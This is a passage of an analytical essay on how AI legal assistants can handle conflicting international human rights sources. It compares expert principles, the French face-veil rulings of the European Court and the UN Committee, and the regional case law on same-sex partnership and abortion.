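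Article 26 of the ICCPR prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as race, colour, sex" and several others, ending with "other status". Principle 2 of *The Yogyakarta Principles* (International Panel of Experts, 2006) adds sexual orientation and gender identity. Adding sexual orientation was a small change, because "such as" leaves the list open and the UN Human Rights Committee had already interpreted "sex" to include it.

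Other principles go further beyond the treaty. Article 16 guarantees everyone "recognition everywhere as a person before the law". Principle 3 repeats this and adds that states must not require surgery, sterilisation or hormone therapy before legally recognising a person's gender identity.

A second panel expanded the text in 2017, after a drafting committee had invited public submissions. *The Yogyakarta Principles plus 10* (2017) adds nine principles and 111 obligations for states. The 2006 text had called for identity papers that mention gender to match the holder's own sense of it. The 2017 text calls on states to stop registering sex and gender on birth certificates, passports and driving licences, and to decriminalise sex work, abortion and begging. Its introduction tells states to comply "as a legal obligation", although the document also includes interim rules for states that still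 register sex or gender.

### How courts and states received Yogyakarta

Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay sponsored a presentation of the original Principles at UN headquarters in 2007. Nine national human rights institutions from the Asia-Pacific region met in 2009 to discuss how to respond to them, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Conclusions of the Workshop on the Role of National Human Rights Institutions* (2009). Other governments were hostile. When the UN special rapporteur on education cited the Principles in a 2010 report on sex education, Russia objected that governments had never agreed to them.

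That year the Supreme Court of the Philippines ruled in favour of Ang Ladlad, a party for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people that the election commission had refused to register on moral grounds. The court relied on the national constitution, and also cited Article 26 and the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of "sex". But it rejected the party's claim that the Yogyakarta Principles were binding, because some of them were "not reflective of the current state of international law" and the party had not analysed their legal status. In a passage reproduced by HURIGHTS OSAKA (2010), the court called the principles at best *de lege ferenda*, meaning law as it ought to be.

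In 2014 lawyers cited the same Principles to the Supreme Court of India in a case about transgender people's rights. The court held that India should follow them where they are consistent with the fundamental rights in its constitution, and it recognised a right to identify one's own gender. According to LegalFly's *NALSA v. Union of India*, Parliament removed the statutory version of that right in 2026, and opponents are challenging the change in the Supreme Court. An assistant asked about the Principles' legal force would therefore need to know which country the user is in and whether the law there has changed recently.

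### Existing law or reform?

The main objection to restatements is that experts can present a reform they want as existing law, without persuading any government to accept it. The drafters deny doing this. The Yogyakarta panel wrote that its text reflects "the existing state of international human rights law" and will need revision as the law develops. Mendel writes that the aim at Johannesburg was "to distil existing standards", with a solid basis in the practice of democratic states. But Mendel also writes that the Principles reflect the direction in which the law "is, or should be, developing", and how the law should develop is a matter of opinion.

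A better defence of the drafters is that a restatement of only settled law would add little to the treaty, and that courts sometimes later adopt positions that experts took before the law was settled. In April 2017 the European Court ruled that France could not make people undergo treatment likely to sterilise them before changing the sex on their birth certificates, much as the Yogyakarta experts had written in 2006. But the same judgment allowed France to require a psychiatric diagnosis, a requirement that the expanded Principles rejected for all states seven months later.

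The Principles state both of these rules as firm obligations, so a reader of the Principles alone could not have known which one a court would accept. Coliver's frank assessment of Principle 6 is in a separate commentary, and Mendel repeats it in a footnote.

The Johannesburg Principles base their definition of national security on the one in the Siracusa Principles, so an AI system that retrieved both texts might mistake them for two independent sources that agree. Mendel considers this definition "probably an unrealistically high standard, despite its pedigree", since even the attacks of 11 September 2001 hardly threatened the existence or territory of the United States.

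### A question about sedition

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether a government may jail someone for urging a crowd to despise it without calling for violence.

Under the ICCPR, it is unclear whether the government may punish the speech, because that depends on whether punishment is "necessary" for national security or public order. General comment No. 34 makes a violation likely, since the government would have to link the speech directly to a specific threat. The Johannesburg Principles prohibit the punishment outright, which makes their answer the easiest to quote, but they have the least authority of the three texts.

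Courts disagree on the point. In 2023 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, ruled that prosecutors could use Trinidad and Tobago's sedition law only against people who intended to incite violence or disorder. Tam Tak-chi, a Hong Kong activist convicted of uttering seditious words, relied on this ruling in his appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *Hong Kong court affirms landmark sedition conviction for pro-democracy activist* (2024) reports that the court said the ruling applied only to Trinidad and Tobago's law.

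The ICCPR applies in Hong Kong, where the sedition law listed seven kinds of seditious intention, including inciting violence and raising "discontent or disaffection", according to the Hong Kong Court of Appeal's *March 2024 Tam Tak Chi Judgment* (2024). The trial judge sentenced Tam, an opposition activist, to 21 months in prison on the sedition charges. The city's highest court unanimously upheld his conviction in March 2025, according to JURIST's *Hong Kong top court affirms conviction of opposition activist under repealed sedition law* (2025). The same court had already dismissed the claim that such offences restrict expression disproportionately as not reasonably arguable, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Sedition as an Occupational Hazard for Hong Kong Journalists*.

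A good reply would tell the user that the UN Human Rights Committee's guidance weighs heavily against such a punishment, that a group of experts would prohibit it outright, and that some courts allow it. Developers could make replies like this more likely by labelling each rule they give a model with the body that wrote it and whether it is binding. They could also look for a treaty or committee decision that supports the experts' rule, as the Philippine court did.

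Without such labels, a model may wrongly learn to favour the Johannesburg rule over the treaty's vaguer words if its developers reward definite answers or test it on questions that have a clear correct answer. It might then tell a user in Hong Kong who is planning a speech that international law protects it, without mentioning that a court there could still send the speaker to prison.

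## The French face-veil ban: one law, two opposite rulings

Labelling each rule with the body that wrote it helps a model rank an expert text below a court ruling, but it helps less when two official interpreters disagree about the same law. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld France's ban on covering the face in public. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the ban violated the ICCPR. Both answers were definite, and much of the disagreement comes from the margin of appreciation, which the European Court applies and the Committee does not.

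### A schoolbook and the margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights gave the classic statement of the doctrine in *Case of Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside, a London publisher, had bought the British rights to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a reference book for children of twelve and over by two Danish authors. It had 208 pages, 26 of them about sex. In 1971 the police seized more than 1,200 copies, and a court fined Handyside £50 under the law on obscene publications and ordered the police to destroy the books. Foster remarks in *Fifty years after Handyside* that the prosecution revealed much about the public morals of the British establishment.

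Handyside pointed out that the book circulated freely in most states of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention. Even in Britain, a Glasgow magistrate had acquitted a bookseller prosecuted over it. He argued that punishing him was hardly "necessary" to protect morals if so many authorities could tolerate the book.

The Court rejected his complaint by thirteen votes to one. It found no uniform European idea of what morals require, and reasoned that national authorities know their own societies better than international judges do. Each state therefore had some room to decide whether a penalty was necessary. England could punish the publisher of a book that Denmark allowed without either country breaching the Convention.

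The Court still makes the final decision, checking whether a restriction has a permitted aim and whether the state's reasons for it are "relevant and sufficient". Hermann Mosler, the only judge who found a violation, thought the measures could not have been necessary when about 90% of the copies had reached the public anyway.

The Court allows states a wide margin on morals, on relations between the state and religion, and on general policies about which people in a democracy can reasonably disagree. It allows a narrower one when a restriction affects an intimate part of someone's identity. The width of the margin usually depends most on whether European states agree. The margin is narrower if nearly all the other states have abandoned the rule in question and wider if their laws vary, which is why the doctrine also matters in cases on abortion and same-sex partnership. A state in the minority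 can still win, as the United Kingdom did in Handyside.

For decades the margin of appreciation existed only in the Court's judgments. Protocol 15, an amendment in force since 2021, added it to the Convention's preamble, which now affirms that states have the main responsibility for securing rights and enjoy this margin under the Court's supervision. The preamble doesn't specify how wide the margin is, so the addition settles few cases. But it weakens the complaint that judges invented the doctrine without anyone's consent, because every state in the Convention had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect.

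The margin affects how an AI system should read a ruling of "no violation". In Handyside's case, the Court stressed that the Convention never obliges a state to restrict a right. It held that England was allowed to punish him, not that England should have. A classifier trained on judgments labelled "violation" and "no violation" could easily learn to treat the second label as approval.

### The law of 2010

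Act No. 2010-1192 provides that nobody may wear clothing intended to conceal the face in a public space. "Public space" covers streets, places open to the public and places that provide a public service. The Act exempts face coverings that other laws require or authorise, and those worn for health or professional reasons or as part of sports, artistic events or traditional festivities. France's Constitutional Council added an exception for places of worship. The maximum fine is 150 euros, and a court can order a citizenship course as well as or instead of the fine. Forcing someone else to cover her face carries up to a year in prison and a fine of 30,000 euros.

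The Act does not mention Islam or women, but the debate that led to it was about the niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes visible, and the burqa, which also covers the eyes with mesh. A parliamentary commission estimated that about 1,900 women in France wore such veils at the end of 2009, out of a population of about 65 million.

The government had also consulted the Conseil d'État, its legal adviser and the country's highest administrative court. The Conseil doubted that a general ban would survive a legal challenge and suggested requiring people to show their faces only where needed for public order or identification. Parliament passed the general ban with a single vote against.

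### S.A.S. v. France

The applicant in *S.A.S. v. France*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2014, was a French Muslim woman born in 1990, whose name the Court kept secret. She filed her complaint on the day the ban took effect, before anyone had fined her. She said that nobody in her family had pressured her to wear the veil, that she wore it only when her spiritual feelings moved her to, and that she would remove it for identity checks.

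The Court accepted that the ban interfered with her private life and her freedom to manifest her religion. The law was clear, so the outcome depended on whether the ban had a permitted aim and was necessary to achieve it. France gave four reasons for the ban.

| France's reason | Was it a permitted aim? | Did it justify the ban? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public safety | Yes | No. France had not shown a general threat, and it could simply require people to show their faces when there was a particular risk or a suspicion of identity fraud. |
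| Equality between women and men | No. A state cannot invoke equality to ban a practice that women themselves defend. | The question did not arise. |
| Human dignity | No. The Court had no evidence that veiled women meant to show contempt for others. | The question did not arise. |
| "Living together" | Yes, as part of protecting "the rights and freedoms of others" | Yes |

"Living together" translates *vivre ensemble*, a phrase from the French debate. The government argued that people in a shared space owe each other a minimum of openness, which includes showing their faces. The Convention mentions no such duty, but the Court accepted that the face matters in social life, and that France could regard a veil as a barrier that infringed other people's right to live in a sociable public space. It admitted that the idea was flexible and therefore open to abuse, and promised to examine carefully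 whether the ban was necessary.

Many of the court's next findings counted against France. The ban affected very few women and could isolate them at home. France's own human rights commission and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had opposed blanket bans. The judges were also "very concerned" by reports of Islamophobic remarks during the debate on the law.

In the ban's favour, it left people free to wear any religious clothing that did not hide the face, and the fine was among the lightest available. Neither point explains why the ban was necessary. The Court upheld the ban because it saw allowing or forbidding the full veil in public as "a choice of society", which a democratic parliament had made. France therefore had a wide margin of appreciation, and the ban fell within it.

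In 2010 the Court had ruled against Turkey for punishing members of a religious group who wore turbans and black tunics in the street. It called that case the closest to the French case, but distinguished it because the Turkish group's clothes left the face visible and because the French ban was not expressly about religion.

Although only France and Belgium had such a ban, the Court found no European consensus against one, because several other countries were debating a ban and in others the veil was so rare that the question had never come up.

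Fifteen of the seventeen judges found no violation of religious freedom or private life, and all seventeen found no unlawful discrimination. The Court acknowledged that the ban had particular effects on Muslim women, but held that the reasons for restricting religion also justified these effects.

Judges Angelika Nussberger and Helena Jäderblom dissented on religion and private life. They called "living together" "far-fetched and vague" and could not find a right of others that the veil infringed. They wrote that nobody has a right to make contact with strangers against their will, and that private life includes "the right to be an outsider". They noted that people socialise in ski helmets and carnival masks. Unlike the majority, they treated the absence of a ban in 45 out of 47 member states as strong evidence of a consensus.

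The two counts used the same facts. The majority asked whether states had taken a position against bans, and the dissenters asked how many had considered one necessary. The Court's most important test for how wide the margin is can therefore give opposite results, depending on how the judges treat countries that have never legislated.

Even the majority warned that a state that passes such a ban risks reinforcing stereotypes and encouraging intolerance. They wrote that it was not for the Court to rule on whether such legislation was desirable.

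### Yaker and Hebbadj v. France

Sonia Yaker and Miriana Hebbadj routinely wore the niqab, and each received a fine after the police stopped her in Nantes in 2011. According to France, Yaker received another fine when she refused to uncover her face at the entrance to the court that was about to hear her first case.

Both women complained to the European Court, where a single judge rejected their applications soon after the ruling in S.A.S. They then went to the UN Human Rights Committee. France objected that it had accepted the Committee's complaints procedure only for matters that no other international body had considered. The Committee replied that the European Court's letter had given the women no real reasons, so nobody could tell whether the Court had looked at the substance of their complaints. If the letter had explained the rejection, the Committee might never have ruled on the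 ban.

The UN Human Rights Committee decided both cases on 17 July 2018, in nearly identical terms. In Yaker's case, it applied the same kind of test as the European Court (*Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)*, 2018). It accepted that the ban restricted her religious practice and that French law clearly provided for the restriction, then considered France's two aims.

The Committee agreed that a state may sometimes require people to show their faces for public safety and order. But France had banned the veil everywhere and at all times without describing any specific and significant threat. It also had not explained why covering the face for religious reasons was dangerous when covering it for sport or a festival was not.

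On "living together", the Committee recognised that a state may want to promote sociability. But it insisted that a state restricting one person's religion to protect the rights of others must identify those rights and the people who hold them, which France had not done. The ICCPR contains no right to interact with anyone one meets in public or to be undisturbed by someone else's veil. The Committee added that even if the aim were legitimate, France had not shown that a criminal ban was proportionate or the least restrictive way to achieve it.

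The Committee then considered discrimination in more detail than the European Court had. The Act's exceptions covered most other reasons for hiding the face, so it banned "little more than the full-face Islamic veil". The parliamentary debate had been about that veil, and the police had enforced the law mainly against women who wore it, including in most of the 1,111 checks made by February 2014. The Committee found discrimination based on gender and religion together, because the law disadvantaged Muslim women who chose the veil compared with other people who covered their faces.

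France had argued that it stayed within its margin of appreciation, as the European Court had held. The Committee did not mention the margin in its reasoning. Its chair at the time, Yuval Shany, explained why in IJRC's *UN Human Rights Committee Condemns “Burqa Ban,” Countering European Court* (2018). He said the European doctrine had developed among like-minded democracies, while the Committee applies universal standards to a much more varied group of states. He added that the Committee considers a margin "problematic" where the rights of religious minorities are at stake.

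Two of the thirteen members who took part dissented. Yadh Ben Achour thought that the niqab degrades women and that society has a right to recognise its members by their faces. He asked why the Committee protected this custom when it condemned others, such as polygamy, that their followers also consider religious. José Manuel Santos Pais said the public safety argument had become stronger since 2014 because terrorists had attacked Paris and Nice.

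Five members who voted against France still thought that the full veil had helped men to subjugate women, and that France was entitled and even obliged to act against that. But they wanted France to try education first, or limited rules without criminal penalties, such as a rule for teachers in state schools.

### Why the two bodies disagreed

*Banning the Full-Face Veil* (Cleveland, 2021) is the most useful comparison of the rulings. Sarah Cleveland, a law professor at Columbia University, is not a neutral observer, because she was a member of the Committee, took part in both decisions against France, and signed two opinions supporting them. She discloses this role at the start of the article.

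One difference she identifies is in the treaties' wording. The European Convention lets a state limit religious practice to protect "the rights and freedoms of others", while the ICCPR says "the *fundamental* rights and freedoms of others", which is arguably narrower. The Committee relied on that word when it asked France which fundamental rights the veil infringed.

The wording can't fully explain the opposite rulings, though. Nussberger and Jäderblom demanded a specific right even though their treaty lacks the word "fundamental", and Ben Achour found one under the treaty that includes it. If interpreters can reach either result under either treaty, the extra word probably matters less than their willingness to accept a government's account of what society needs.

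The two bodies also demanded different evidence. Both rejected the safety argument because France had not shown a threat. On "living together", the Committee kept asking for specifics, while the European Court accepted that France perceived the veil as a barrier. Evidence about the women was available. Researchers at Ghent University had interviewed 27 women in Belgium who wore or had worn the veil, and told the Court that bans led such women to avoid going out. The Open Society Foundations had interviewed 32 in France and found that they had not been coerced and that most had active social lives. The samples are small, and women who agree to interviews may not be typical, but the findings bear directly on whether a veil prevents people from living together. The Court did not test France's claim against them. Brems, in *Face Veil Bans in the European Court of Human Rights*, also objects that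 the bans and the debates about them have been based on assumptions.

The Act's exceptions made a large difference to the discrimination claim. Cleveland notes that the European Court did not examine them, although the applicant had pointed out that the law let people cover their faces for Christian festivals but did not let a Muslim woman do so even during Ramadan. Once the Court had treated the law as neutral and the restriction on religion as justified, it had little left to decide about discrimination. The Committee looked at what the ban still covered after the exceptions and concluded that the law was much less neutral than its wording suggested.

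The most important difference between the two bodies is probably how much they defer to governments. Cleveland explains the Committee's reluctance to defer by arguing that if France may require women to uncover their faces for the sake of "living together", a government like Saudi Arabia's could require women to cover theirs for the same reason. The Committee supervises more than 170 states, so it has to consider how other governments would use its reasoning. The European Court supervises fewer states and presumes that they are democracies that respect rights, though that presumption is sometimes generous.

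The facts also differed. S.A.S. wore the veil occasionally and had paid no fine, while the other two women wore it routinely and had been prosecuted. Cleveland thinks these differences may have influenced the rulings. They seem unlikely to have mattered much, since the European Court assessed the law as a whole and accepted that it seriously affected women who chose the veil.

### For and against the Court's restraint

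There is a good argument for the European court's restraint, though its judgment can seem timid, especially when read alongside the dissent. Cleveland finds parts of the judgment's reasoning "more political than principled".

French legislators had debated the subject for about a year and heard Muslims and non-Muslims before voting almost unanimously for the ban. Voters can remove legislators who get it wrong, but not the Court's judges in Strasbourg. Reasonable people differ on how much openness strangers owe each other, and the answer may depend on a country's habits in ways that outsiders miss. *The Sociability Argument for the Burqa Ban* (de Vries, 2021) defends such bans on moral grounds under certain conditions, while acknowledging that most scholars who have written about them are opposed. If the Court imposed one answer on every such question, it would take over decisions that democracies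 usually make for themselves.

The Court also has more reason than the Committee to be cautious. A ruling against France would have obliged France to change a law that nearly its whole parliament supported, and Britain's refusal to let prisoners vote had already shown that a government may defy the Court. The Committee can be bolder partly because governments are free to ignore its decisions.

The Court did not accept all of France's arguments. It rejected equality and dignity as grounds for the ban, and held that safety did not justify it. Governments elsewhere that wanted to ban the veil for those reasons would find little support in the judgment.

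The main objection to judicial restraint in this case is that protecting unpopular minorities is one of the main reasons for having a human rights court. The near-unanimous vote is good evidence of what most French people wanted, but the complaint came from within a group of about 1,900 women whom most French people disagreed with. Deferring to local knowledge is also harder to justify when the complaint comes from the local people who know most about wearing a veil.

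Another problem is that the Court promised a careful examination because "living together" was open to abuse, but then deferred to France on whether the ban was proportionate to that aim. This deference left little protection against abuse. The Court could have respected the parliament's choice of aim and still asked France why a carnival mask is compatible with living together and a niqab is not. The Committee did ask, and France had no good answer. On that point the Committee's reasoning is better than the Court's, even if international judges should usually leave social policy to parliaments.

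The Court's restraint also has effects beyond the case. By 2021, according to de Vries, Denmark, Austria, Latvia and Bulgaria had adopted bans. This partly supports the Court's view that Europe had no settled position. But the judgment may also have encouraged governments by showing them that the Court would uphold a ban, and each new ban makes it harder to argue that there is a European consensus against bans.

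### What France did next

The UN Human Rights Committee told France to compensate the two women, review the law and prevent similar violations, and asked for a report within 180 days. Six years later, its *Concluding observations on the sixth periodic report of France* (2024) listed both cases and two others among those in which France had failed to provide an effective remedy. The Committee urged the government to "reconsider its position" on Views in general, which suggests that France's resistance extended beyond the veil cases.

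Cleveland points out that the European Court allowed the ban but did not require it, so France could satisfy both treaties by narrowing or repealing the law. She calls the rulings "inconsistent but not contradictory" and argues that a state with several human rights obligations must meet the most protective one.

Bajgar and Horenovsky's rule for disagreements, to avoid anything that any of the bodies might consider a violation, gives the same result. It works here because neither body thought that France had to ban the veil. But if the most protective ruling always wins, the margin of appreciation has no effect, because a permission from one body never counts against a prohibition from another. An AI system built on the rule would follow the Committee in every dispute of this kind, and its developer would have rejected the European Court's view of democracy without arguing against it.

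### Does the ban violate human rights?

If a student asks an AI assistant whether the French face-veil ban violates human rights, the assistant could truthfully reply that the official interpreters disagree. In 2014 the European Court held by fifteen votes to two that the ban does not violate the European Convention, because France had wide discretion to decide how people should live together. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the ban violates the ICCPR because it restricts religion without sufficient reason and discriminates against Muslim women. Only the Court's judgment is binding, and France has kept the law. The assistant could add that both bodies rejected France's argument that public safety justified the ban.

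If the student then asks who was right, the assistant can set out the arguments and could reasonably say that the Committee's point about the exceptions is hard to answer. It should present that as an assessment of the reasoning, because there is no higher court to confirm it.

An assistant that cited only the European Court would probably tell the student that the ban is compatible with human rights. But the Court decided only that the European Convention permits the ban. It did not rule on other treaties or endorse the ban. The mistake would matter more if the user were advising a government outside Europe, where the European Convention would not apply but the ICCPR might. An adviser who relied on the judgment to defend a ban on security grounds would also be using an argument the Court rejected.

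Citing only the Committee could do more immediate harm. Suppose a woman who wears the niqab is moving to Lyon and asks whether she may wear it in the street. If the assistant tells her only that the ban violates her human rights, she may think she can't be punished. But the police can report her for an offence, a French court can fine her, and the European Court has already upheld the law. She needs to know about the fine before she hears about the Committee's ruling.

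The woman and the student are asking about the same law, and both need the same two rulings, but in a different order and with different emphasis. To help either of them, a database entry for a ruling would have to record whether the body found a violation, which treaty it applied, and whether it judged the law itself or only whether the state had stayed within its margin of appreciation.

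## Same-sex partnership and abortion in the regional systems

On same-sex partnership and abortion, a developer has to compare four human rights systems: the European, the Inter-American, the African and the UN Human Rights Committee's. People disagree deeply about both subjects, so an AI system that misstates a ruling can easily seem to be taking a side.

A state can recognise a same-sex couple, for example by letting them inherit from each other, without letting them marry. The European Court holds that human rights law requires states to recognise same-sex couples but not to let them marry.

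### Europe: recognition, but not marriage

Horst Schalk and Johan Kopf complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Austria would neither let them marry nor recognise their relationship in any other way. By the time the Court ruled in 2010, Austria had introduced registered partnerships. The Court held that the European Convention does not oblige states to open marriage to same-sex couples, and that Austria had been free to choose when to introduce an alternative. But it accepted that a stable same-sex couple has a "family life", which Article 8 of the Convention protects.

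In *Oliari and Others v. Italy* (2015), the Court went further and held that Italy had to give same-sex couples some kind of legal framework. It relied partly on the Italian Constitutional Court's call for such a framework and on Italian public opinion. This reasoning left room to argue that the duty applied only to Italy.

In *Case of Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that every member state must offer same-sex couples "adequate recognition and protection". Russian registrars had turned away three couples because the country's family code defines marriage as a union between a man and a woman. The Court ruled against Russia by fourteen votes to three, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Russia violated Article 8 by failing to recognise same-sex couples*. States may choose a form of recognition other than marriage. The Court mentioned maintenance,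 tax, inheritance and duties of mutual help as matters that a state's legal framework could usefully cover, but did not set out a required list.

Russia argued that it was protecting the traditional family. The Court called that aim legitimate, but could not see how recognising same-sex couples stopped different-sex couples from marrying or harmed their families. It also rejected Russia's appeals to majority opinion and the protection of children.

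The number of states that recognised same-sex couples mattered a good deal. These states were a minority of the Council of Europe in 2010, 24 out of 47 in 2015, and 30 by 2023. According to *Strasbourg, Russia and the Right to Same-Sex Marriage*, Russia objected that a new duty would need a new agreement, such as a protocol. In a similar argument among scholars, Zuzana Vikarská wrote that the judgment "creates a new right", while Verfassungsblog's *No New Rights in Fedotova* replies that the Court only interpreted an existing right in light of present-day conditions.

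In July 2026 the Court ruled that Poland had discriminated and had breached a Polish child's right to private life by refusing to recognise a parent-child relationship established in Britain, where the child's two mothers were civil partners. It found no breach of the child's and birth mother's right to family life, according to ACA-Europe (2026), an association of supreme administrative courts. The ruling does not change the duty to recognise couples.

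### The Americas: the same institutions for everyone

Costa Rica asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what states owe same-sex couples. In *Advisory Opinion OC-24/17* (2017), the court answered that states owe them "full access to all the mechanisms that exist in their domestic laws", expressly including marriage. A state that has difficulty changing its institutions may take time over the reform, but it must give same-sex couples equal rights in the meantime.

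The European duty is to give same-sex couples adequate legal recognition, while the Inter-American duty is to give them whatever other couples have. A civil partnership that covered inheritance and maintenance might satisfy the European Court but would not satisfy the Inter-American Court if other couples could marry. An advisory opinion does not bind a state as a judgment against it does, although the Inter-American Court expects states to take its opinions into account. Costa Rica opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2020.

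### The UN Human Rights Committee: an old ruling and newer advice

Two lesbian couples from New Zealand complained that registrars had refused to let them marry. The UN Human Rights Committee, in *Ms. Juliet Joslin et al. v. New Zealand* (2002), found no violation. Article 23 of the ICCPR gives the right to marry to "men and women", while the treaty's other rights belong to "everyone" or "all persons". The Committee concluded that the treaty obliges states to recognise as marriage only the union of a man and a woman. Because the treaty has a specific article on marriage, its general ban on discrimination could not change the result.

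Two members, Rajsoomer Lallah and Martin Scheinin, agreed but added that the ruling left states free to allow same-sex marriage. They also said that denying same-sex couples the benefits of marriage could still be discrimination, since these couples cannot choose to marry. The Committee applied similar reasoning a year later, when it ruled against Australia for refusing a pension to the surviving partner of a male war veteran.

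The Committee has not decided another complaint about the right to marry since Joslin. Roos and Mackay (2019), in *A Shift in the United Nations Human Rights Committee's Jurisprudence on Marriage Equality?*, argue that two later cases against Australia point towards a change. The Williams Institute's *Same-Sex Marriage and Partnership Rights in International Law* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It examined 96 sets of concluding observations that three UN committees issued to states between 2016 and 2024, and found support for same-sex marriage in 44 and for civil partnerships in 35. It reports that the Human Rights Committee has described same-sex marriage as a right under the ICCPR, and argues that national courts should stop citing Joslin. The report's view of where the Committee is heading is reasonable, but the Committee has not overruled Joslin, and concluding observations carry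 less weight than a reasoned decision on a complaint.

### Africa: violence, but not partnership

No African regional body has ruled on whether states must recognise same-sex couples. The nearest text is Resolution 275, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2014. It condemns violence against people because of their real or perceived sexual orientation or gender identity, and urges states to prevent and punish such violence. The resolution is not binding and does not mention partnership or marriage.

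The Commission's dispute with governments over the Coalition of African Lesbians shows why it may be slow to go further. In 2015 the Commission gave the group observer status, which lets an organisation take part in its public sessions. The African Union's Executive Council, made up of government ministers, told the Commission to withdraw the status, citing African values. The group asked the African Court for an advisory opinion on whether the Council could do this, but the Court held in 2017 that it had no jurisdiction, because the African Union did not recognise the group. The Commission withdrew the status in 2018. It turned down three other organisations in 2022, partly on the grounds that the African Charter does not expressly recognise sexual orientation as a right.

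| System | Must a state recognise same-sex couples? | Must it open marriage to them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Court | Yes, in an adequate form of its choice | No |
| Inter-American Court | Yes, with the same rights as other couples | Yes, according to an advisory opinion |
| UN Human Rights Committee | No general ruling, though recent advice to states supports it | No in 2002, though recent advice to states supports it |
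| African system | No ruling | No ruling |

### Two rulings on Irish abortion law

Until 2018, Ireland's constitution protected the right to life of the unborn equally with the mother's, and abortion was lawful only if the woman's life was at real and substantial risk. Women could lawfully travel abroad for an abortion.

In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), a European Court of Human Rights case, all three applicants had travelled to England for abortions. A and B had wanted them for reasons of health or well-being. C had a rare cancer and feared that the pregnancy endangered her life, but could not establish whether she qualified for an abortion in Ireland.

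The Court held that Article 8 does not confer a right to abortion, but that the state must justify a ban because it interferes with a woman's private life. It found for Ireland on the claims of A and B, by eleven votes to six, because the ban protected a moral view that Irish voters had endorsed, and women could lawfully go abroad for an abortion and get information and medical care at home. It unanimously found a violation in C's case because Ireland had no effective procedure for deciding whether a woman qualified for a lawful abortion.

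The European Court of Human Rights accepted that most European states were more permissive. A and B could have had an abortion on request in about 30 of them, and A could have had one on health and well-being grounds in about 40. But the Court held that this did not narrow Ireland's margin of appreciation, because European states did not agree on when life begins, and a state's freedom to protect the unborn extended to how it balanced that protection against the woman's rights. In a joint dissent, six judges called this one of the rare times that a consensus had failed to narrow the margin. In Fedotova, the practice of 30 states helped narrow it. A language model that learned to predict the Court's rulings by counting states would therefore get one of these two cases wrong.

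Doctors told Amanda Mellet in the 21st week of a wanted pregnancy that the foetus would die in the womb or shortly after birth. She went to England for a termination and flew home twelve hours after the delivery because she could not afford to stay longer. A courier later delivered the baby's ashes without warning. In *Mellet v. Ireland*, the UN Human Rights Committee (2016) found that Ireland had subjected her to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, interfered arbitrarily with her privacy, and discriminated against her.

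Ireland relied on the European judgment and argued that it had balanced the rights of the woman and the foetus. The Committee replied that the ban on cruel treatment allows no justification, so balancing did not apply. On privacy, it weighed the two and found Ireland's choice unreasonable in her circumstances. On discrimination, it compared her with women who carried a dying foetus to term. Those women kept their public health care and received bereavement support. The Committee told Ireland to change its law, including the constitution if necessary.

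The Committee reached the same conclusions in 2017 in the case of Siobhán Whelan, whose foetus also had a fatal condition. Irish voters removed the constitutional clause in 2018. The law now allows abortion on request in the first twelve weeks and later in some circumstances, including fatal foetal conditions.

### A treaty that names abortion

The African Union's 2003 protocol on women's rights, the Maputo Protocol, is much more explicit about abortion than the older treaties. Article 14 requires states to authorise medical abortion after sexual assault, rape or incest, and where the pregnancy endangers the woman's mental and physical health or the life of the woman or the foetus. More than forty states have ratified the protocol, though Kenya and Uganda entered reservations to this clause.

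Africa therefore has the clearest treaty text on abortion but no ruling on same-sex partnership, which is a reason not to rank the regions from strict to liberal. Even the Maputo clause needs interpretation, because someone has to decide how much danger to a woman's health is enough to permit an abortion.

### What Beatriz v. El Salvador left open

In 2013 a 22-year-old Salvadoran woman known as Beatriz was pregnant with a foetus that had no chance of surviving after birth because much of its brain was missing. She had lupus, which had damaged her kidneys, and her first pregnancy had made her illness worse. El Salvador banned abortion without exception.

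In April, a hospital committee agreed by majority that doctors should end the pregnancy, and noted that this would be safest before 20 weeks. But its members doubted it was legal. The hospital had already consulted several public authorities, which gave contradictory replies. Beatriz's lawyers asked the country's Supreme Court to order the procedure, but the court refused in late May. Doctors performed a caesarean section in June, at about 26 weeks, and the baby lived for five hours.

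In *Case of Beatriz and Others v. El Salvador* (2024), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the state had violated Beatriz's rights to health, personal integrity, private life and an effective remedy. The Court attributed the violations to legal uncertainty. Doctors had no protocol and feared prosecution, and the Court found that the resulting delay was dehumanising treatment that amounted to obstetric violence. It ordered El Salvador to adopt guidelines for pregnancies that endanger a woman's life or health.

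The Court did not decide whether the total ban itself breaches the American Convention. It also declined to rule on Beatriz's right to life, because doctors had disagreed about the danger and the Court did not think it should choose between them. The Court's summary of the judgment requires guidelines that give "legal certainty", but does not specify when they must allow doctors to end a pregnancy.

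Commentators on both sides noticed the gap. Ochoa and Yamin (2025), in *A Dangerous Departure*, call the ruling a "missed opportunity" to defend reproductive rights, and Carvalho de Mello (2025), in *Beatriz v El Salvador*, objects that the Court put procedural clarity ahead of substantive rights. De Jesús Castaldi, an expert witness in the case, considers the judgment more significant for what it leaves out, since a broader ruling could have affected eight countries with similar bans (*The IACHR's ruling "Beatriz vs. El Salvador"*, 2025). The Court neither upheld nor struck down the ban, so an assistant that reported either outcome would be wrong.

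### Why the systems differ

The wording of the treaties explains some of the divergence on abortion. The Maputo Protocol has an explicit clause on it, the American Convention protects life "in general, from the moment of conception", and the European Convention does not mention conception. Wording explains very little of the divergence on marriage, because the ICCPR, the European Convention and the American Convention all give the right to marry to "men and women". The Human Rights Committee thought that this phrase limited the right to marriage between a man and a woman, while the Inter-American Court thought it protected that kind of marriage without excluding others.

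Much of the disagreement on partnership arises because the cases were decided at different times. When the Committee decided Joslin, only the Netherlands had opened marriage to same-sex couples, just a year earlier. The European Court found no duty to recognize same-sex partnerships in 2010, but found a general duty in 2023. If the Committee follows its recent advice to states, its next decision on marriage will probably depart from Joslin.

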